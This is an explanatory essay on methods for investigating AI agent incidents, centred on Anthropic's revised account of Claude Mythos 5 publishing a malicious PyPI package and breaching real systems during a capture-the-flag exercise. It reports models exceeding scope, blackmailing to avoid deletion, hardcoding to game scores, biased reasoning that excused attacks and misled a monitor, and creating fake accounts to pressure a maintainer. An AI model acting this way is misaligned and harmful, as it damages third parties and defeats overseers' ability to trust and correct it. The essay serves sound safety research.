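Removing the deadline therefore lowered the deletion rate by somewhere between 25 and 65 percentage points, and rewording it made almost no difference. The deadline contributed to the deletions but wasn't the only cause, because the agent still deleted the folder in 30% of runs without it. If the investigators had run each version only 10 times and seen 7 deletions with the deadline and 3 without, the interval would have run from about zero to 80 points, and they could have concluded very little. Small effects need far more runs, about 400 of each version to distinguish a rate of 18% from one of 13%.

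The interval covers only chance variation between runs at one point in one transcript. It doesn't account for a badly made edit or a grader that miscounts. Investigators should also choose the hypothesis and the outcome to measure before testing, because if they try twenty edits that have no effect, they can expect about one to look significant.

Unedited reruns are useful on their own because they show whether the original action was typical. In one of the Claude incidents, the model called off its attack on a real company, but Anthropic found that it did so in only 5.5% of reruns.

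*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of investigation. The system looks for unexpected behaviour in transcripts, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures the effect of each over 30 responses. In one case it traced a coding error to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should remove the error. The researchers treat only the measured results as reliable and expect many of the system's written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong.

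### How an edit can mislead

An edit may not fully remove the suspected cause, or it may accidentally change something else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists both problems and a less obvious third, that one cause can hide another.

In *Why did my model do that*, an earlier set of case studies, researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority, and the model blew the whistle in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as the effect of any other single edit. The rate came close to zero only when the researchers removed several reasons together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it did have an effect once some of the stronger reasons were gone. An investigator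 who tested only the country change by itself would have wrongly ruled the country out as a reason.

The model's justifications were a poor guide to these results. It endorsed many motives at once, and it cited at least one of them more often than ethical concern, which had the largest effect.

Long runs are harder to test. After an edit, the agent may issue commands it didn't issue during the incident, so another model has to invent the tool outputs, and an unrealistic output can change what the agent does next. The earlier transcript may also contain harmful actions that the agent simply continues. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests restarting from different turns to narrow down which ones mattered.

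### When a clearer instruction removes the behaviour

In two of the essay's cases, the key evidence came from changing the instructions or the procedure. In one, Singh explicitly told Gemini 3 Pro to use only a specified tool. When the tool was corrupted, the model broke the rule, which looked like deliberate deception. Singh then explained what to do if the tool didn't work, and the behaviour disappeared.

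In the other case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at mathematics in general. It had a set of problems for measuring progress, and it often blatantly tailored the prompt to those problems, a form of cheating called hardcoding. When the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of hardcoding, it stopped hardcoding. The essay concludes that the cause was poor judgement and not an attempt to game the score.

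Both results are evidence against a determined intention to break the rules, since a model with that intention would have had reason to continue. They also suggest an easy remedy. But they don't show that the model was unaware of what it was doing. The essay defines misalignment by whether the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and a model could know this and still stop when reminded, as a driver who knows they are speeding may slow down at a sign.

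The forced self-check is particularly hard to interpret because it reminds the model of the rule but may also suggest that somebody will read the answer. The researchers could separate these effects by telling the model in some runs that nobody will read the answer. If the hardcoding came back, avoiding detection would be a better explanation than forgetting the rule.

Another case in the essay examines intent more closely. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a code library, but errors already in the code blocked its change. In 13% of runs it worked around the check, against its instructions, and it often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. To test whether reluctance was the cause, the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of workarounds fell steadily, as that explanation predicts. To test whether the model had misunderstood the task,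 they described the situation to it in the third person. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The model did not choose a narrower review after a workaround, although a model that knew it had done wrong might be expected to. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that they could easily be wrong because the model may have suspected a test or been confused by the choice.

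These cases are a good reason to check for innocent explanations, but investigators shouldn't assume one. The essay's ten cases were chosen because they had turned out to be benign. Anthropic's investigation, by contrast, started with an innocent explanation in July and replaced it with a more worrying one in September. The related paper, *Model Incrimination*, is about building a case against a model as well as clearing it.

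### Editing the reasoning

Suppose investigators replace "this folder is unused" with "this folder holds the only backups" in the agent's reasoning, and deletions fall from 30 in 40 runs to none. This shows that text in the reasoning can affect what the agent does, but not that the original line did.

In the original run, the deadline may have caused both the deletion and the remark about the folder. If so, the remark had no influence on the deletion. Replacing the remark would still prevent the deletion, because the replacement gives the agent a strong new reason to stop, so this result doesn't show that the original remark caused the deletion.

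Removing the line without replacing it is a better test. If the agent deletes the folder just as often, the line wasn't necessary. Investigators have to check that the agent doesn't restate the same thought in other words, which would make the line look less important than it was. If the agent deletes the folder less often, that is reasonable evidence that the line mattered, although the gap may also have disrupted the reasoning.

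*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports two studies of models that blackmailed a person to avoid deletion. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Hopman and colleagues cut the rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18% by removing an instruction that told the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. An investigator who read only the reasoning would probably have blamed self-preservation and missed the instruction.

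Further evidence comes from inside models. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In those cases, editing the reasoning might still change the answer, but the original reasoning wouldn't explain why the model first chose it.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests the narrower claim that each step in the reasoning depends on the premises given for it. This can expose an argument that is only for show, but even an argument whose steps depend on one another may have had no effect on the action.

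Prefills also need a control, because adding any text can change what follows. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the model called off its attack in 5.5% of runs without a prefill and 14% with a neutral one. An investigator who compared a meaningful prefill only with the unedited transcript would have attributed the whole difference to the prefill's content, when part of it may have come from the interruption.

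### Rebuilding the scenario

Resampling can't easily show whether the problem would have arisen in the first place, because it starts from a transcript in which that may already have happened. To test this, investigators have to rebuild the scenario and run it from the beginning. They need the original instructions and files and a convincing imitation of every outside service. If the behaviour recurs across many runs, the incident wasn't a fluke. Investigators can also run other models in the same scenario to see whether the problem is specific to one model.

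The rebuilt version should keep the features that may have caused the incident. If the original task was impossible, the rebuilt one has to be impossible too, even though *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that practice scenarios always include a legitimate way to finish the task. Investigators can then add a second version with a way out. Anthropic tried a similar change by resampling, and one of the models gave up its task when it had an approved way to do so.

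Changing who would be harmed can also be revealing. The essay reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and was very hard to stop by prompting, but most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers made it play against a human. They would have been more worried if the cheating had continued.

The main weakness of rebuilding a scenario is that the rebuilt version really is a simulation. If an agent said it attacked a real system because it believed the system was simulated, that belief will be correct in the rebuilt version. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and it expects that this produced higher rates of such behaviour than a fixed environment would have. Differences between versions of a scenario are therefore more useful than the rate in any one version.

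### Turning activations into text

The remaining tests examine the model's internals. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the numbers in an activation into a readable paragraph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic.

An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation in place of an input word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the activation. The closer the estimate is to the original activation, the better the pair has performed.

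At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The researchers measure progress as

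fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The pair typically scores 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, since a good score doesn't prove that they do. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two parts aren't communicating in a hidden code. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, and the NLA's description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations.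 This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that could influence what the model wrote.

One of their cases resembles what an incident investigator might face. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think it registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

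### Why the descriptions can be false

The training rewards a description for identifying the right activation, even if it gets some details wrong. An airline could find a lost suitcase from the description "blue, with a sticker from Paris", even if the sticker was from Lyon. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that false additions carry no penalty if the reconstruction stays the same. Its researchers changed individual claims in the descriptions from a publicly released NLA, and could detect that the reconstruction depended on them for only about 2% of the prominent specific claims. The other claims weren't necessarily false, but a good reconstruction score was no evidence that they were true.

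*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar gap. An automated monitor picked the description of the right activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one to four false claims, the monitor picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same distinction to using NLAs to explain why a model behaved as it did.

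Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims in NLA descriptions. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific source that the text didn't mention. A description's general theme was more reliable than its names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading descriptions with these patterns in mind. However, they established the patterns using claims that can be checked against the input text, and a description of what the model intended can't be checked that way.

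Longer training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful. Chen's alternative training method limited this increase while keeping the descriptions useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on questions that matter to investigators, such as whether a hint had misled a model. They improved the results and reduced false claims, partly by drawing on several layers and positions in the model, but extended training worsened performance on some tests.

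The template lens is simpler. Researchers collect the activations that come just before a particular word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text and average them. They then measure how closely an activation from the incident resembles that average. A high score for "perhaps" during a confident statement might indicate unexpressed doubt. The lens can't produce a false narrative, but it gives only a score for a single word, which leaves a lot to interpretation. Anthropic regards agreement between the lens and an NLA on the same concept as meaningful evidence. Such agreement suggests that the concept was present in the activations, but not that it caused the action.

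Activation readings have so far done poorly on questions of cause. Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Opus did no better when it could also use an NLA or any of the other activation-reading tools tested than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools might be more useful for behaviours like concealment. For now, the researchers advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive only.

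Lindsey (2026) points out in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Lindsey describes improving, evaluating and using methods that inspect activations as increasingly urgent. Activation readings are most useful to an investigator when they suggest an influence the reasoning never mentioned, which a resampling experiment can then test.

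### Which methods deserve the most trust

Anthropic prefers the chain of thought and follow-up answers because of researchers' experience with them. It is less certain about resampling and interpretability results, which depend heavily on the test setup and are more open to interpretation.

Karvonen and colleagues found that activation readings added nothing to a careful reading of the transcript, which supports part of this ranking. *Why did my model do that* also calls reading the chain of thought a key first step.

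But the ranking looks wrong for establishing causes. In the same case studies, controlled changes to the prompt or environment were by far the best way to verify a hypothesis, and the whistleblowing experiment showed how far a model's stated motives can differ from the measured ones. Anthropic's July explanation also relied on the kind of evidence the company trusts most. A badly designed change can mislead, but other researchers can inspect it, add a control and rerun the experiment. They have no comparable way to correct a sincere but mistaken explanation from the model.

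Anthropic's account is less clear-cut than the ranking suggests. Anthropic relied on AI graders to label so much text that it is most confident in results that compare labels across conditions, such as those from resampling. A grader that is slightly too strict will distort a single rate, but it should affect the edited and unedited runs about equally.

The chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions don't deserve the same weight, since only the chain of thought could have influenced the action. Training might make follow-up answers more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the measured results of thousands of prompt edits, and both became much better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers, even though the training didn't include hints. Nobody has yet shown that such training improves an agent's explanation of its part in an incident.

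Experience with reading chains of thought may also become less valuable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Investigators who learned to interpret older models could therefore be too confident about what an omission from a newer model's chain of thought means.

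## The Claude Mythos 5 incident: an explanation given in July 2026 and revised in September

In July 2026 Anthropic explained an attack by its model Claude Mythos 5 largely by what the model had written about its own situation. Six weeks later, after rereading the transcript and rerunning the model from several points in it, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but the tests showed that this remark was a poor guide to how the model handled evidence and to what would make it stop. The tests don't prove that Mythos 5 was lying.

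### What the model did

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open in the environment, which the evaluation company Irregular had built. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

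Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of a 1,881-action run. It had read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, though presumably not on the real registry.

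Getting an account took more than 1,300 further actions. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. The model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems then installed the package, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another.

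Outsiders can check some of this without relying on the model or Anthropic. The journalist Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone using the name Boyd, in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the open web, correctly identified the package as mlflow-ui. The model's beliefs left no such trace, so outsiders cannot check them this way.

### The July explanation

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 believed the package registry was part of the simulation. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model.

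The same account included good reasons for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, and took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that somebody had staged the systems. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. Anthropic also said that the effort required would probably have made a human participant realise that this was no longer just an exercise.

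The transcript showed that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated. To conclude from this that the incident was an operational failure, Anthropic had to assume that the model believed what it wrote, had formed that belief honestly, and would have stopped if it had known the environment was real. Both an honestly mistaken model and one looking for a reason to continue would write "this is a simulation", so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing between them, and repetition adds little.

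Anthropic revised its explanation in stages. On 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported two preliminary findings, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It left open whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. On 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) said that Anthropic should have avoided such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It attributed the mistake to the company's wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

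Anthropic still considers the misconfiguration the immediate cause, and believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Its revised explanation adds a failure by the model. Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

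### Evidence that the model could read

Anthropic showed the incident's tool outputs one at a time to separate instances of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In the original run, the reasoning clearly treated only three outputs (1.1%) as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% were real.

The method explains part of this gap, because the separate instances had to answer the question and the original model could ignore it. But leaving out the outputs the original model ignored raises its figure only to about 1.5%. (Three cases are 1.1% of roughly 270 actions, so Anthropic seems to have scored only a fraction of the run.) The separate instances also lacked the prompt, which contained a false statement about internet access, but that statement hardly justifies dismissing so many outputs.

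Mythos 5 also tended to interpret evidence that its environment was real as evidence of an elaborate simulation. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

A comparison with other Claude models suggests that the misleading prompt was not the whole problem. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and the other models the transcript up to action 67, where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and sampled one more turn. Mythos 5 declined to go ahead about 23% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time, though they had the same prompt and evidence, and most of the others declined in 53% to 67% of samples. The comparison is limited because one turn is a short test and a model may find it easier to abandon a plan that another model made.

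### Answers that changed with time and audience

Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged in about 88% of its replies that its actions might do so. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went live.

The model was most willing to admit a risk of real harm at about the time it chose the harmful plan, which fits poorly with the July explanation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might cause harm. But the question may have prompted the model to think of the risk.

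Two of the biggest changes followed compaction, in which software shortens the context. After the first compaction, at about action 870, acknowledgement fell to almost nothing. After the second, at about action 1,690, it jumped to around 40% and then settled near 30%. The stated belief may therefore have depended partly on what happened to remain in the shortened context.

Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. They were also slightly less common just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that neither effect is large, and the four-point difference could easily be noise. The effect of privacy is harder to dismiss, because a promise of secrecy gives the model no evidence about whether a server is real. But the promise may suggest that there is something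 to confess, so some of the extra admissions may be due to the wording of the question.

Mythos 5 also often changed its answers when challenged. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced the scope of its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

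### Changing the evidence

Anthropic ran resampling experiments to test whether the stated belief controlled the action. It went back to action 58, when Mythos 5 was only exploring, and to action 67. At each point it edited the preceding tool output, or inserted a new one, to make the system look more real or more fake, for example by changing the system's certificate details. It then let the model continue for five turns.

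At action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs without the signs of reality and 88% of runs with them. The signs barely affected what it did. It took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs whichever version it saw, and in roughly 74% to 89% of runs from action 58. In one run, it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

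This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the attack had depended on a belief that the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. However, a model could write that a target might be real while still thinking a simulation much more likely.

Anthropic then added one line to the tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

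So the model's belief did matter, and the July explanation was partly right. Mythos 5 would apparently have left this target alone if something had stated outright that it was real. But the experiments undermine the idea that the model made an innocent mistake. It accepted weak evidence that the environment was simulated but required near-proof that it was real, and it continued the attack as long as any doubt remained. Anthropic found five places in the original reasoning where the model noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Anthropic points out that the model wasn't considering a harmful action in any of them, so they show indifference about practical questions and perhaps nothing more.

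The model's answers were also fragile in a related test. At the end of some reruns, before the model committed to the plan, Anthropic asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said that they would or might in 10% of unedited runs, 17% of runs with signs of reality and 3% of runs with signs of fakery. The error bars for the first two figures overlap. The 10% figure is also far below the 88% that Anthropic got by pausing the original run at about the same stage. The two experiments set up the question differently, and neither percentage can measure what Mythos 5 believed.

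Another experiment pointed to a cause that the model never mentioned. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence. Models may simply give more weight to recent instructions, but under either explanation the result has little to do with whether the internet was real.

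### Readings from inside the model

Anthropic used its two tools for interpreting activations to look for doubts the model had not written down. The template lens, which scores how closely activations resemble single words, found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated. The figure for matched control sentences was only slightly lower, at 8.2%.

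The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the description from the NLA, which turns activations into paragraphs, indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded.

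A description that says a real payment page has loaded may not reveal what the model believed. "Real" could mean only that the page worked, or that it matched what the model knew of Stripe. NLAs also invent details, and Anthropic used a control for the lens but reports none for the 44 actions.

Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA's descriptions consistently mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says the phrase may be benign and just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued.

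The company treats these readings as inconclusive, though it notes that they support the same conclusion as the follow-up questions. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It concludes that the model's confidence in the simulation was not justified and "perhaps not genuine", which is much weaker than a finding that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it.

### Two other models that attacked real systems

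The other two incidents from the July report involved the older Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Both models also wrote that their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic's tests supported those statements more than they supported Mythos 5's.

The internal research model lost its assigned target when that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it believed were other competitors' targets, and got into one of them. Near the end it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

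Opus 4.7 searched for its fictional target and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote that the website was real and had real users, but attacked anyway, assuming that a site reachable from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. It made the same mistake about the same company in four separate runs.

Anthropic tested each model at the point where its stated reason should have mattered most:

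| Model | Change to the run | Result in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Real company's details made to look fake | Stopped in 0% |
| Internal research model | Neutral text added to its reasoning | Stopped in 14% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning made to assert that the situation is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning made to assert that the internet is simulated | Stopped in 0% |
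| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record added showing a years-old business | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner added stating that access is not permitted | Acted in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | User's note added prohibiting access | Acted in 0% |

What the internal research model wrote about reality strongly affected what it did, which makes its stated reason for stopping believable. The prefills alone wouldn't establish this. The fake company details are a better test, but a fall from 5.5% to zero is small. Even if the edit had done nothing, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no stops in 40 reruns.

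The 5.5% figure also undermines another July conclusion. Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its most recent model stopped once it realised the target was real. In most reruns from the same point, however, the model carried on for at least the next ten actions. Whether it would have stopped later depends on how independent its decisions were. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

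The internal model's reading of the evidence was also biased. Separate instances read 66% of the observations from its testing period as signs of a real system, while its own reasoning did so for only 31%. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When it was shown only unambiguous evidence that the environment was real, it never attacked the targets, but it always looked for others that might be simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias in every follow-up answer, and it gave up the whole task when the instructions let it stop without penalty. Given that option, it quit within four turns in every rerun that began where its target disappeared. An investigator can therefore give more weight to its account of why it stopped than to its account of why it thought the internet was a replica.

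Opus 4.7's remark that the target was real deserves a lot of weight because it was correct, anyone could check it, and it gave the model no excuse for the attack. It is harder to tell whether the model really thought it had permission. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version. If so, the banner cut the rate of action by between 28 and 64 percentage points, while the business record made almost no difference. As its reasoning would lead one to expect, permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior, but whether the target was real did not. Most of the actions it still took with the banner in place involved only reading, such as browsing public pages.

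Opus 4.7 probably held a real but unexamined belief that it had permission. In its reasoning during reruns, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked directly whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of samples. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. The remedy is different from the one for Mythos 5, because clear scope instructions would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack, whereas a reminder of scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns. Anthropic saw the same fading in all three models, but only Opus 4.7 pointed to permission as the deciding factor in its own account.

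In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its July search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended, and between those attempts it broke into somebody else's system. Anthropic is less worried about this case, largely because of the model's repeated attempts to quit. Those attempts are actions in the log, so the judgement doesn't rest on anything the model wrote about its wishes.

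### How the reasoning misled a monitor

Mythos 5's reasoning also made a safeguard less effective. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which use a Claude model to review transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged around 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor just the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted.

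METR found the opposite with GPT-5, whose raw reasoning helped monitors catch hidden tasks. The results probably differ because GPT-5's reasoning revealed a secret assignment, while Mythos 5 did not hide its actions but explained them in a way that made them look harmless.

Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. Nothing in the user's messages, the tool calls or their outputs triggered a flag, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may have been hard to recognise from those alone.

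Investigators who use analysis agents face the same risk, because these agents are monitors that work after the event. Investigators can have one agent read the full transcript and another read only the actions and outputs, then closely examine the places where their findings differ. In the Mythos 5 run, the findings would have differed on about half the transcript.

### Causes the transcript could not contain

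Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. One plausible contributor is that Anthropic left out training exercises in which the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because its employees found it much more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake.

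A later experiment supports this. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with a broader set of such exercises, starting from a checkpoint midway through the model's reinforcement learning. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the checkpoint. A model did the grading and there were only 12 scenarios, but the difference is in the expected direction.

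Training may also have taught Mythos 5 to assume that it was in a simulation. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, mostly computer tasks with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, it excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was fake. In one, it used a colleague's credit card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was right that these environments were simulated. These excuses became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have steadily rewarded them.

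Even a completely accurate chain of thought would not have shown that Anthropic had left out a set of exercises. In its August post, Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, but it didn't name the models involved. Anyone weighing Mythos 5's reasoning would want to know whether it was one of them.

### Whether the pattern recurs

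A single transcript could be a fluke, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both the infrastructure and the people were real.

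Harm always came with a stated belief that something was fake, which fits both the July explanation and an excuse. The changing versions of the story look more like an excuse, but the exercise can't settle the matter because its environment really was simulated.

The UK's AISI has better evidence from a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 evaluation runs. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so a misconfiguration can't be blamed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

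AISI investigated its own incident independently of Anthropic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and questioned the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that the targets were simulated can't explain those attacks, unless being asked changed the model's view.

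The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is also sensible for incident investigations, since otherwise a model could clear itself by writing one sentence about a simulation.

### METR's investigation

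Anthropic has run all the experiments so far on the four Claude incidents. It also developed the models, and had already published one explanation that it had to withdraw. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of the reasoning, but checking the reruns requires access to the model.

METR can do this. By 9 September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it.

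As of 23 November 2026, METR had not listed a report on these incidents among its publications, so it had no published conclusions to compare with Anthropic's. It had published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers could easily mistake these reviews for the investigation, especially the one titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from the risk report, describe their review as relatively lightweight, and did not have the access that Anthropic has since promised to independent evaluators.

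## Reasoning records before courts and regulators

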